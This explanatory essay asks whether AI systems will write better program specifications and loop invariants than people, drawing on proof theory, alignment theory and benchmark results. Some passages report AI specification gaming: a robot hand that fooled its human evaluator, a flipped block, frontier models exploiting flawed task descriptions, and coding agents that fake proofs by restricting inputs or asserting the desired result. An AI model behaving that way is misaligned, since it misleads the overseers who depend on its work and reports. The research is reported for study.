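# Will AI write better specifications and invariants than people, and what would be left for people to do?

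## Invariants, specifications and what makes one better than another

A specification is a statement of what a system should do, independent of how it does it. An invariant is a property that stays true throughout a process, or under a stated class of changes. To show that software is correct, programmers prove that it meets its specification, using invariants to extend the proof from the start of a computation to its end. Both ideas also apply outside software. A conservation law in physics is an invariant, and the reward that engineers give an AI system in training is a specification of the behaviour they want.

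People have written such statements by hand for most of the history of computing. *Formal Specification* (van Lamsweerde, 2000) traces the practice to the late 1940s, when Alan Turing observed that notes about a program's state at chosen points make the program easier to reason about. In the late 1960s, Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur turned such notes into a method of proof. Large language models, the AI systems that generate text and code, now write specifications and invariants too. Whether they do it better than people depends on what "better" means, and the word covers several qualities that don't always occur together in practice.

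### What a specification contains

Van Lamsweerde defines a formal specification as a statement, in a formal language and at some level of abstraction, of the properties a system should satisfy. A computer can check statements in a formal language because the language has exact rules of grammar, meaning and inference. The specification of a single function usually consists of a precondition, which describes the inputs the function has to handle, and a postcondition, which describes the correct outputs for each of those inputs.

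*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must sort the items in a list at positions divisible by three and leave the rest alone. The specification has three conditions: the output contains the same items as the input, the items at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on are in non-decreasing order, and all other items stay where they were. It includes no sorting method, so two programs with no code in common can both satisfy it. For this reason, Wing (1995), in *Teaching Mathematics to Software Engineers*, treats a specification as an abstraction of many legitimate implementations.

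### A loop invariant, step by step

Invariants usually appear in proofs that a program satisfies its specification. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example. A counter *a* starts at 0, and a loop makes *m* passes, where *m* is a positive whole number. On each pass, *a* unpredictably goes up or down by one. A second variable, *j*, keeps track of the passes.

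```
a = 0;  j = 1
while j <= m:
    either a = a + 1 or a = a - 1
    j = j + 1
```

The task is to prove that *a* ends between −*m* and *m*. This is plainly true, since *m* steps of size one cannot carry the counter further than *m* from zero. But *m* can be any positive number, so nobody can establish it by running every case. The standard method is to find a property that survives each pass, whatever *m* is. Here it consists of a bound on *a* and a bound on *j*:

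−(*j* − 1) ≤ *a* ≤ *j* − 1  and  1 ≤ *j* ≤ *m* + 1

The property has to meet three conditions.

1. It is true at the start. With *a* = 0 and *j* = 1, the bound on *a* reads 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0, and the bound on *j* holds because *m* is at least 1.
2. Each pass preserves it. Suppose it holds and another pass begins, which means *j* ≤ *m*. The counter was at most *j* − 1 from zero and moves one step, so it is now at most *j* from zero. Since *j* has also grown by one, the bound on *a* holds again. And *j*, which was at most *m*, is now at most *m* + 1.
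3. It is strong enough at the end. The loop stops when *j* > *m*. Together with *j* ≤ *m* + 1 this forces *j* = *m* + 1, and the bound on *a* becomes −*m* ≤ *a* ≤ *m*, which was the goal.

Without *j* ≤ *m* + 1, the rest of the invariant is still true and each pass still preserves it, but the proof fails at the last step, where only *j* > *m* is available. If *m* = 3, for example, a state with *j* = 10 and *a* = 9 satisfies the weakened invariant and the stopping condition, but 9 is outside the range from −3 to 3. The program never reaches that state, but the weakened invariant does not exclude it, and the proof may use only what the invariant contains. ChatGPT-4o left out this same condition when Li and colleagues gave it the problem.

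The goal itself, −*m* ≤ *a* ≤ *m*, also fails as the invariant, because a pass may not preserve it. It holds before and after every pass of every real run, but with *m* = 3, the state *a* = 3, *j* = 2 satisfies it and the next pass may take *a* to 4. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, call a property inductive if it is true at the start and each pass preserves it from any state that satisfies it. So a true statement about a loop can be too weak to prove the goal, or it can fail to be inductive.

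Furia and colleagues describe the right invariant for a loop as a generalised form of the loop's goal. In the counter example, replacing *m* by *j* − 1 in the goal gives the bound on *a*, and the bound and the goal coincide when the loop stops. They argue that to understand a loop is to understand its invariant. For example, Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger. Starting from 18 and 12, the pair becomes 6 and 12, then 6 and 6. The numbers change but their greatest common divisor stays at 6, which is why the method works.

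Other kinds of invariant follow the same pattern. A class invariant is a property that every object of a certain type has when a program creates it and keeps through every operation on it. In dynamical systems, an invariant is a region that no trajectory leaves once inside. Physicists call the speed of light invariant because it is the same for observers moving at different velocities.

For any comparison between people and AI, it matters whether an invariant is a requirement or only helps to prove one. The counter's invariant only helps to prove the required range, from −*m* to *m*, and a machine can check it against the three conditions no matter who proposed it. The proof takes the range itself as given. But a bank may require that no account ever falls below its agreed limit. That invariant is part of the specification, and somebody has to decide that it is the right rule.

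### Soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if it rejects no correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. Whether behaviour is correct depends on intent, meaning what the person or group asking for the system wants from it, whether or not they have said so.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates", which can be read in two ways. One user wants to keep a single copy of each number, so that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,2,3,4]. Another wants to remove every number that repeats, which gives [1,3,4]. The table shows how well four candidate specifications match what each user wants, ignoring output order.

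| Specification | User who wants [1,2,3,4] | User who wants [1,3,4] |
|---|---|---|
| Any output is acceptable | Sound, incomplete | Sound, incomplete |
| The output has no repeats, and all its numbers come from the input | Sound, incomplete | Sound, incomplete |
| The output has one copy of each number in the input | Sound and complete | Unsound and incomplete |
| The output has one copy of each number that occurs exactly once in the input | Unsound and incomplete | Sound and complete |

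The specification in the second row looks reasonable on a quick reading, but an empty list satisfies it. The other two rows show that a specification is sound or complete only with respect to a particular user, since the same text is both sound and complete for one user and neither for the other.

For the user who wants [1,3,4], Lahiri offers a postcondition requiring that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. This rules out [1,2,3,4] but accepts [1,1,3,4], because neither condition limits how many times a number may appear in the result. Completeness is hard to achieve even in a two-line example written by a specialist.

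Researchers do not agree on what "sound" and "complete" mean for a specification. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) call a specification sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. Lahiri uses the two words the other way round, so the flaw that Lahiri calls incompleteness is unsoundness in their paper.

### Verification and validation

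Verification checks that a system satisfies its specification, and validation checks that the specification is the one people wanted. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives the software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 version, in which the question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?"

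Proof that a program meets its specification is no evidence that the specification matches the requirement. Suppose the requirement is to sort a list, and the specification demands only that the output be in increasing order. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would pass. The verifier checks the program only against the specification, not against the English request behind it. The paper's test cases include 182 pairs in which a requirement and a formal contract disagree. All 182 contracts pass verification, because the designers of the underlying benchmark chose cases with that property.

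The gap grows when one AI system writes both the program and the specification. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes how such a system can obtain a worthless proof by restricting the permitted inputs to an easy case or by adding a rule that simply asserts the desired result.

Van Lamsweerde gives a reason to doubt that a more detailed formal specification could close the gap. A formal statement contains terms, and somebody has to explain what each term refers to in the world. If that explanation is itself formal, its own terms need explaining, and so on without end. The explanations have to stop at an informal account that people understand, and no proof shows that the formal terms match that account.

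### Five measures of "better"

We can compare specifications and invariants on five measures: whether they are true, strong enough, faithful to intent, readable, and focused on what matters.

Truth means that the system behaves as the statement describes. Truth alone is easy to achieve. Wing reminds her students that the formula "true" is an invariant of every system, and the weakest one.

A statement is strong enough if it excludes everything it needs to exclude. The counter's invariant was no longer strong enough once the upper bound on *j* was gone. Specifications that are too weak are common in practice. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods that older tools and language models had produced and a verifier had accepted, and found that 22.7% had no postcondition at all. Others had subtler faults. One method swaps the case of a letter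 and returns any other character unchanged. The generated postcondition required only that a lowercase letter yield some capital letter, so turning "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. The precondition also excluded valid inputs such as "+". The verifier had accepted the specification despite both faults, and repairing it meant strengthening the postcondition and weakening the precondition.

A formal statement is faithful if it agrees with the informal meaning it is supposed to express. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification faithful if it accepts exactly the behaviour that the informal problem allows, which means it is both sound and complete relative to what was intended. A specification can be true of a program and fully determine its output but still be unfaithful, as with the user who wanted [1,3,4] and received a correct proof about [1,2,3,4].

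Readability matters because somebody has to approve the specification. Van Lamsweerde says that reasonably well-trained people should be able to read and check a good specification, and cites a fairly simple rule about the order of events that took six levels of nested operators to write in a standard temporal logic. Clients, domain experts and programmers also need different views of the same system, and a form that suits an automatic tool may suit none of them.

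The last measure, focus, is the hardest to score. Van Lamsweerde wants a specification to be minimal, free of properties that are irrelevant to the problem or that matter only to one particular solution. InformIT's *Using TLA+ to Write Specifications for an Asynchronous Interface*, a book chapter on a specification language, calls choosing the abstraction the hardest part of the job. Wing illustrates why such choices matter with programs that reclaim memory by copying the data still in use from an old region to a new one. Traditional designs kept to the invariant that the user touches only the new region. Nettles and O'Toole tried the opposite invariant, that the user touches only the old region, and their designs were simpler to build and analyse. Preferring one invariant to the other was a discovery about design, and a proof checker can't rank the two because each holds in the system built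 around it.

These measures can conflict. An extra condition may make a statement stronger but harder to read, and a short statement may be easy to read because it omits something. An AI system could therefore do better than people on truth and strength but worse on faithfulness or focus.

### Four kinds of oracle

Evidence about who does better also depends on the oracle, which is whatever settles whether a proposed answer is right.

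A proof checker is the strictest test of an invariant. It can confirm with little computation that a loop invariant meets the three conditions for all inputs, so an AI system can make many guesses and keep one that passes. The result can be judged without comparing it to human work. Passing shows that the invariant is true and strong enough to prove a given goal, but not that the goal was right.

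An expert's reference answer is more thorough but takes far more work. Yang and colleagues spent several person-weeks writing and cross-reviewing specifications for all 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Comparison with such answers can show that an AI system falls short of experts, but it is poorly suited to showing that the system surpasses them, because a departure from the reference counts as an error even where the reference is wrong. For example, Lahiri reports that expert reviewers had labelled a specification for finding the common elements of two lists "strong", although an empty list satisfies it. Test cases with known answers are a partial substitute. Agarwal and colleagues use the official tests from programming contests, together with inputs that competitors devised to break each other's programs.

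We judge a proposed law of nature or behaviour by checking it against measurements. An equation that predicts new data better than the experts' equation is better by this test, even if the experts disagree. But the data are always finite, so several equations may fit them equally well.

The remaining option is a person's judgement, which is unavoidable when the question is what somebody wants. Lahiri goes further, holding that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness. But people are easy to fool. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator believed it had succeeded.

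### Why the question arises in AI alignment

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, faces the specification problem because a capable system optimises the objective it receives, including any mistakes in it. In one case that Krakovna and colleagues recount, designers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot flipped the red block over. The objective was incomplete in the sense defined above, since it accepted a flipped block. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds that the training environment may also be flawed, so that a system can exploit a bug to bypass the task even under a reasonable reward. Such flaws tend to become more harmful as capability grows, because a stronger optimiser finds loopholes that a weaker one misses. In the experiments of *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*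 (2022), larger models earned more of the reward they were trained on and less of the reward the designers cared about. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model tested, most of them from 2025, exploited flawed task descriptions at least some of the time in most of eight settings. In four pairs of open-weight models, training in step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that people must get better at specifying tasks as AI systems get better at finding unexpected solutions. Having AI systems write the specifications is one way to keep pace, provided that what they write is faithful.

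## What theory proves about the limits of specifying

Mathematicians have proved two kinds of limit on how well any person or machine can write specifications and invariants. Computational limits apply to questions that have a definite answer but no procedure that always finds it, such as whether an arbitrary program meets its goal. Informational limits apply to questions about intent, where the available evidence fits several answers and more computing power doesn't help to choose between them.

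### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Returns the square of its input" is such a property, and so is "satisfies this specification", unless every program satisfies the specification or none does.

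The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops (the halting problem). Suppose we had a perfect detector of squaring programs. To find out whether program A stops on input *i*, we could write a new program T that takes a number *n*, runs A on *i*, ignores the result and then returns *n*². T is a squaring program if A stops, but never returns anything if A runs forever. Running the detector on T would therefore show whether A stops, which no algorithm can do in general, so the detector cannot exist. With small changes, the argument works for any other behaviour.

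For any proof checker that accepts only valid proofs, some programs meet their goal but have no invariant that the checker would accept as proof of it. This follows from Rice's theorem. Many goals have the form "the program never reaches a bad state". If such a goal is false, a computer that tries every input for longer and longer will eventually find the failure. If every true goal had an invariant with a proof that the checker accepted, a computer could find them by going through all possible texts, shortest first. Alternating between these two searches would settle every goal, which contradicts Rice's theorem. A better search doesn't help with programs that have no acceptable invariant. Adding axioms to the checker lets it verify some of them, but there will still be others that the enlarged checker can't verify.

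The theorem leaves a lot of room in practice. It covers all programs at once, so experiments have to show how often a method succeeds on the programs people actually write. It does not apply to systems with finitely many states. Developers can also refuse any program that comes without a proof. Nobody then has to analyse arbitrary code, because the author can choose, from the many programs that satisfy a specification, one with an invariant they know how to state. An AI system that writes the code and the invariant together has this easier task.

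### Programs whose strongest invariant is computable

For restricted kinds of program, researchers have located the limit much more precisely. Most of this work concerns polynomial invariants, which are equations between program variables that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The strongest polynomial invariant at a point in a program is the set of all such equations that always hold there. A finite list of them is always enough to generate the whole set.

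Hrushovski, Ouaknine and colleagues (2018), in *Polynomial Invariants for Affine Programs*, gave an algorithm that computes this set for every affine program. In an affine program, each assignment sets a variable to a weighted sum of variables plus a constant, such as *x* := *y* − 3*z* + 7, and there are no tests: wherever the program branches, it may take any branch. An ordinary program becomes affine if one ignores its tests and approximates its other assignments. One of their examples is this loop, which updates both variables at once:

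```
x = 3;  y = 2
while 2y - x >= -2:
    (x, y) = (10x - 8y, 6x - 4y)
```

The values run (3, 2), (14, 10), (60, 44) and so on, and it isn't obvious whether the loop ever stops. With the test removed, the strongest polynomial invariant is a single equation, which can be rearranged as *x* − *y* = (3*x* − 4*y*)². At the start both sides equal 1. Each pass multiplies *x* − *y* by 4 and 3*x* − 4*y* by 2, so both sides grow fourfold and the equation still holds. If *t* = 3*x* − 4*y*, the equation gives *x* = 4*t*² − *t* and *y* = 3*t*² − *t*. Then 2*y* − *x* = 2*t*² − *t*, which is never less than −1/8, so the test always succeeds and the loop runs forever.

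Small additions to the language put the strongest invariant out of reach, as the table shows. The hardness results for loops that multiply variables together come mainly from *Strong Invariants Are Hard* (Müllner, Moosbrugger and Kovács, 2023) and earlier work reported there.

| Kind of program | Can an algorithm compute the strongest polynomial invariant? |
|---|---|
| Affine assignments, no tests | Yes |
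| Affine assignments, with tests for equality | No; it cannot even decide whether one given affine equation always holds |
| Polynomial assignments, a single path through the loop | Unknown; at least as hard as the Skolem problem |
| Polynomial assignments, several possible paths | No |

The Skolem problem asks whether a sequence such as Fibonacci's, in which each term is a fixed weighted sum of the preceding few, ever contains a zero. Müllner and colleagues turn any such sequence into a polynomial loop that reaches the all-zero state exactly when the sequence contains a zero. They then add a variable that drops to 0 and stays there once the loop reaches that state. The strongest invariant of the enlarged loop shows whether the variable ever drops to 0, so a method for computing strongest invariants would also solve the Skolem problem. According to *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global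 Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026), mathematicians can decide the problem when each term depends on at most four predecessors, but not yet for five or more. In October, Bell (2026) described the problem as still open in *An undecidable problem in dynamics*. The table's third row is therefore an open question that a person or an AI system might settle, while the "no" entries are permanent.

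For polynomial programs too, an algorithm can find all the invariants that are polynomial equations up to a fixed degree. No general method can guarantee that it hasn't missed equations of higher degree.

"Strongest" also means strongest among equations. In the earlier example, the counter *a* moves up or down by one on each pass while *j* counts the passes. No polynomial equation connects *a* and *j*, because *a* can take too many different values. The strongest polynomial invariant therefore excludes nothing, and the proof needs an inequality instead.

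Even the strongest polynomial invariant does not settle every question about a program. The mortality problem asks whether some product of matrices from a given finite set, in any order and with repetition, equals the zero matrix. *Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide this even for 2 × 2 matrices of integers. A program with four variables can store such a matrix and multiply it by any member of the set on each pass through a loop. That program is affine, so an algorithm can list every polynomial equation its variables obey, but no algorithm can tell, for all programs of this form, whether the four variables ever reach zero together. The equations don't always settle this because they may also hold in states that the program never reaches.

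### Why behaviour does not settle what a person wants

Instead of specifying what people want, someone could have a machine infer it from what they do. AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The machine observes people's behaviour and looks for the reward function, a score for each action in each situation, that they seem to be trying to maximise.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this cannot work on observation alone, even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. That behaviour depends on both the person's reward function and the planner, the paper's term for whatever turns rewards into choices, including the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the combined result.

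Suppose that a customer in a café always orders tea and never coffee. Three explanations predict this perfectly:

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How the customer chooses | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value | Coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Orders tea whatever the values are | Either |

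Watching the customer in other situations doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover everything the person does. One can score every action the person would take as 1 and all others as 0, or reverse the signs and assume the person picks the lowest-scoring action, or score everything as 0. Asking doesn't help by itself either, because speech is also behaviour, and a thoroughly anti-rational coffee lover would also say "I'd like tea". Even the rational explanation is wrong about real people when it covers everything they do, because it treats every mistake as something they wanted.

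Most people would reject the last two rows as contrived, and Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is the natural way to make that objection precise. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must generate the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Each row of the table adds only a few lines of code to that program, so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing the signs in *any* explanation, including the true one, also adds only a few symbols. Both results hold for programming languages in which such basic operations are short.

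They also conjecture that the explanation we would endorse, which separates wishes from errors properly, is longer than the contrived ones, so Occam's razor favours the wrong answers. They argue that a proper account must put a number on every bias and explain why, for example, an irrelevant figure sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It must also take a position on what counts as rational, and judgements about that vary between cultures and even within one person.

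Critics of the conjecture reply that human wishes are complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the true account of someone's wishes and errors might still be the shortest way to generate what they do. They add that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept, because a physicist could "explain" the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists every event. Defenders answer that a physicist who wants predictions can use any explanation that gives the right ones, but a helper has to separate a person's wishes from their errors to know whether to bring tea or coffee.

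The critics' objection to the conjecture has merit, but it doesn't remove the problem of the sign reversal. In standard versions of the razor, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's weight. If the true explanation were the shortest and its reversal were three bits longer, the reversal would have an eighth of the true one's weight, which is a lot for a hypothesis under which the machine should do the opposite of everything the person wants.

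To break the tie, we have to assume something about what people value or how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and hold that they cannot be learned from observation. Assuming that people mostly choose what they value, for example, eliminates the last two rows. A common version in AI research is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often than worse ones. This is too crude to account for systematic errors. Under that assumption, a person's repeated failure to reach a goal would suggest that they didn't want it.

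We could also look at how the person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could see that her brain estimates the odds from the cards and calls when they are good, money would be the better explanation. But that requires another assumption, about which part of her brain represents "the odds".

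### Objectives that leave something out

People can also state their wishes directly, but they may leave some out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. More of any attribute is always better for the person, and more of any included attribute always raises the machine's score. Under these assumptions, if the machine's optimisation converges, it leaves every omitted attribute at its lowest possible level, because while an omitted attribute is above that level, the machine can give up some of it for a higher score.

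Suppose 10 units of a resource are split between two goods, *x* and *y*, with utility √*x* + √*y*. An even split gives √5 + √5, or about 4.47. A machine that maximizes only *x* puts all 10 units there, which gives √10, or about 3.16. If it starts from 1 unit of *x* and 9 of *y*, utility rises from 4 to 4.47 as it shifts resources towards *x*, then falls to 3.16 as it continues, so someone who checked the early results would see only improvement.

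The loss in this example is limited, because no split gives a utility below 3.16. A person who started with nothing would gain from the machine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that losses can grow without limit under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states that reach any given level of utility must be compact). Second, some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough to do serious harm. Replacing the square roots with natural logarithms meets both conditions. An even split then gives a utility of 3.22, leaving 0.1 units of *y* gives about −0.01, and leaving 0.001 units gives −4.6. Utility keeps falling without limit as *y* approaches zero. Water is a good like this, since no amount of anything else makes up for having almost none.

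The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the objective because these are easier to measure. Utility rises for a while and then falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes they choose.

Two changes to the set-up do help. The first is to forbid the machine from altering anything the objective doesn't mention. If *x* and *y* both start at 4 units with 2 to spare, a machine that must leave *y* alone will raise *x* to 6, and utility goes from 4 to 4.45. But the machine then has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is to let the person revise the objective as the world changes. This yields steady improvement if the objective always contains whatever matters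 most at the moment, the machine wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the machine might waste something, the worst case is so bad that the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

These results concern objectives that a machine maximises without end. They do not cover pass-or-fail specifications, such as "at least 5 units of *x*", although those can omit things too.

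### Inferring preferences or obeying orders

When a person revises an objective by giving orders, the orders may contain mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask when a machine does better by following each order and when it does better by working out what the person wants. They suggest that a self-driving car should yield control to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual control by accident.

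In their model, the person knows how much each feature of an action matters, and the machine does not. In each round the person orders an action, usually but not always a good one, and the machine either obeys or substitutes its own choice. An obedient machine can never do better than the orders it receives. A machine that combines the evidence from all past orders can average out the person's mistakes. If its model of the person is correct, the best such machine does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and it obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. When the person makes more mistakes, the machine eventually gains more over obedience, but it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

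All of this depends on the machine's model of the person, and Milli and colleagues tested what happens when that model is wrong. If the machine considers features that the person doesn't care about, it obeys somewhat more than it should but still outperforms a machine that always obeys. Leaving out features that the person does care about is harmful here too. Orders that make sense because of those features look like errors, so the machine obeys too little and can do worse than one that simply follows orders.

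Some designs are less affected by a wrong estimate of how often a person makes mistakes. One machine acts on the preferences that would make the orders it has received most likely, and its choices stay the same whatever error rate it assumes. The choices of the machine that is optimal under a correct model can change with the assumed error rate. The simpler design also follows a person's first order whenever some set of preferences could justify it.

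This gives a way to detect missing features. For a trial period, the machine obeys every order and checks whether its features can explain each one taken alone. If they often can't, the list of features is probably incomplete, and the machine should go on obeying. In simulations with a ten-order trial, this machine did better than the plain inferring machine when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The paper recommends that machines err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

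The positive result assumes that people are noisily rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann say observation cannot establish. That assumption rules out an anti-rational customer who loves coffee.

### What the theorems imply about AI overtaking people

The computational limits favour neither people nor AI. If a program has no acceptable invariant, a human expert cannot write one, whether or not human thought is a kind of computation. For affine programs, a conventional algorithm already finds every polynomial equation, so neither people nor language models can improve on its answer. Other invariants exist but are hard to find, and no theorem here prevents AI systems from finding far more of them than people do.

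AI systems already help to establish these limits. The research behind *Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices* began in July 2026 with GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, which helped to produce many partial results but no solution. The mathematicians then chose the structure of the final proof and developed it with AI assistance, and OpenAI's coding agent translated the proofs into the formal language Lean. The mathematicians themselves checked that the formal statements matched the mathematical ones, which the proof checker could not do.

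Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to human observers too. People infer each other's wishes well enough because they share assumptions about what others value and what mistakes they make. A machine with the same assumptions could apply them to much more evidence, and might understand a stranger better than another person would. But the theorem shows that neither more data nor more intelligence can make the assumptions unnecessary. People are also imperfect judges of their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions changes people's answers.

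The theorem about omissions implies that a longer list is not always safer, though it doesn't imply that an AI system must omit something. Suppose a person names ten of a thousand things that matter and an AI system names 999. If the one item missing from the AI system's list can fall far enough, maximising either list without limit is disastrous, so even the more complete list would be unsafe to maximise without supervision.

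Of these results, only Milli and colleagues' predicts that a machine will do better than the person it serves, and it does so for ordinary, fallible people. The machine gets better at choosing actions that achieve what the person wants, but the person's wants are still the standard. The mathematics doesn't settle whether the machine should be free to overrule the person.

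## Tests with an automatic checker: loop invariants

The theorems leave open how often AI systems find an invariant when one exists, and only experiments can show that. Loop invariants suit such experiments because a computer can check the answers. In a typical test, the AI system receives a program and an assertion, a condition that should hold at a given point in the program, often the end. The system must then find an invariant that proves the assertion.

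### Guess and check

Most tools that use language models use a method called guess-and-check. The model reads the program and the assertion and proposes an invariant. A verifier turns the three conditions (true at the start, preserved by each pass, strong enough at the end) into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that tries to prove each formula or find values that make it false. If all three conditions hold, the tool has proved the assertion. Otherwise the model gets a report of the failure and guesses again, until it succeeds or time runs out.

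The checker's report depends on which condition failed. *BALI* (Wang, Wang and Cheng, 2026) describes how an earlier tool, Clause2Inv, handles each failure. If the invariant is false at the start, the tool prompts the model for one that fits the initial values. If a pass through the loop can break the invariant, the solver supplies a state in which this happens. If the invariant is too weak at the end, the tool prompts for a stronger one.

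Even a wrong guess can be useful. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, illustrate this with their tool VerIbmc and a short program:

```
x = 1;  y = any integer
while x <= 10:
    y = 10 - x
    x = x + 1
assert y < 10
```

In their example, a model proposes the invariant "*y* = 0, and either *x* = 1 or *x* + *y* = 11". The invariant fails because *y* can start at any value. VerIbmc then splits it at the "and" and tests each half. The first half fails, but the second holds because *x* is 1 before the first iteration and every iteration leaves *x* + *y* equal to 11. When the loop stops, *x* is at least 11, so *y* is at most 0 and the assertion follows.

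### Finding the error in the model's reasoning

Telling a model what failed doesn't always help it repair an invariant. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on 210 problems. The best set-up, which included instructions and worked examples, produced a correct invariant for 78% of them. But the models repaired at most 16% of incorrect invariants, even when the feedback included the values that had caused the failure.

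Li and colleagues saw a similar problem with the counter that moves up or down by one on each pass. Told only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced its useful bound on *a* with the assertion itself, which a pass may not preserve. Their tool, LORIS, looks for the mistake in the model's reasoning instead:

1. The model writes a step-by-step proof of the condition that failed. For the counter, it wrote that the loop ends with *j* > *m*, and then substituted *j* = *m* + 1.
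2. A separate session of the same model translates each step into small implications, such as "if *j* > *m*, then *j* = *m* + 1".
3. A solver tests each implication. This one is false, since *j* could also be *m* + 2.
4. The model receives the faulty step with the reason it fails, and revises the invariant. Here it added the missing bound, *j* ≤ *m* + 1, and the proof succeeded.

LORIS uses small implications instead of a complete proof for a proof assistant, because models often get complete proofs wrong for reasons unrelated to their argument, such as misapplying a theorem. The implications are easier to write, though Li and colleagues still found errors in 18 of the 108 translated steps they inspected. A bad translation may waste a round of feedback, but it can't lead to a false proof, because the verifier still checks the final invariant.

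Li and colleagues ran LORIS five times on each of 460 C programs. With GPT-4.1, it solved 445 at least once, and 93.1% of all runs succeeded. Two earlier tools, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, solved 414 and 409 with the same model. For 140 of the 445 programs, the model's first guess was wrong in all five runs, so LORIS solved them only through feedback. A successful run cost about four cents. On another 50 programs with non-linear properties, such as equations containing squares, the best result was 47 solved, which LORIS reached with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and again with o4-mini.

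The form of the feedback probably explains much of the difference from Akhond and colleagues' result. Even with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of the model Akhond and colleagues tested, LORIS used feedback to solve 199 programs it had failed to solve without it. Pirzada and colleagues also found that adding the solver's counterexamples to the prompt didn't help and often made smaller models do worse.

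Some of LORIS's remaining failures came from misunderstanding the program as a whole, which checking individual steps doesn't correct. In one program, a branch would make a variable negative, but comparing several other variables shows that the branch never runs. GPT-4.1 assumed that the branch could run, and after feedback it changed how it handled negative values but kept that assumption.

### Comparisons with conventional verifiers

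These results show that LORIS improves on earlier tools of its kind, but not that the task needs a language model. Conventional verifiers search for invariants using only logical methods, which researchers have worked on for decades. *InvBench* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with UAutomizer, a leading conventional verifier.

Wei and colleagues tested whether a model's proposed invariant makes the verifier UAutomizer faster, counting the time the model takes. The model proposes one invariant, and UAutomizer checks in parallel whether the invariant is true and whether the assertion follows if it is. On 113 easy problems, which UAutomizer solves alone within 30 seconds, the best model (OpenAI's o3) saved time on 28.3%, and the average speed-up over all 113 was 1.09 times. On 113 harder problems, no model saved time on more than one with a single guess. Three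 existing verifiers based on language models also solved fewer of the hard problems than UAutomizer at the full time limit. Wei and colleagues concluded that such tools did not yet offer a significant advantage.

This result is partly due to the choice of problems. UAutomizer could solve all of them within 600 seconds, so no other tool could beat its total at that limit. Two other comparisons in the same study avoid this bias. On 316 programs that LaM4Inv's designers had used, LaM4Inv and UAutomizer each solved 299, but UAutomizer reached that number within 10 seconds, when LaM4Inv had solved only 144. On 50 problems that UAutomizer could not solve, LEMUR, a tool that adds a language model to UAutomizer, solved 12. In these tests, a language model helped the conventional verifier solve some problems it could not solve alone, but did not replace it on ordinary ones.

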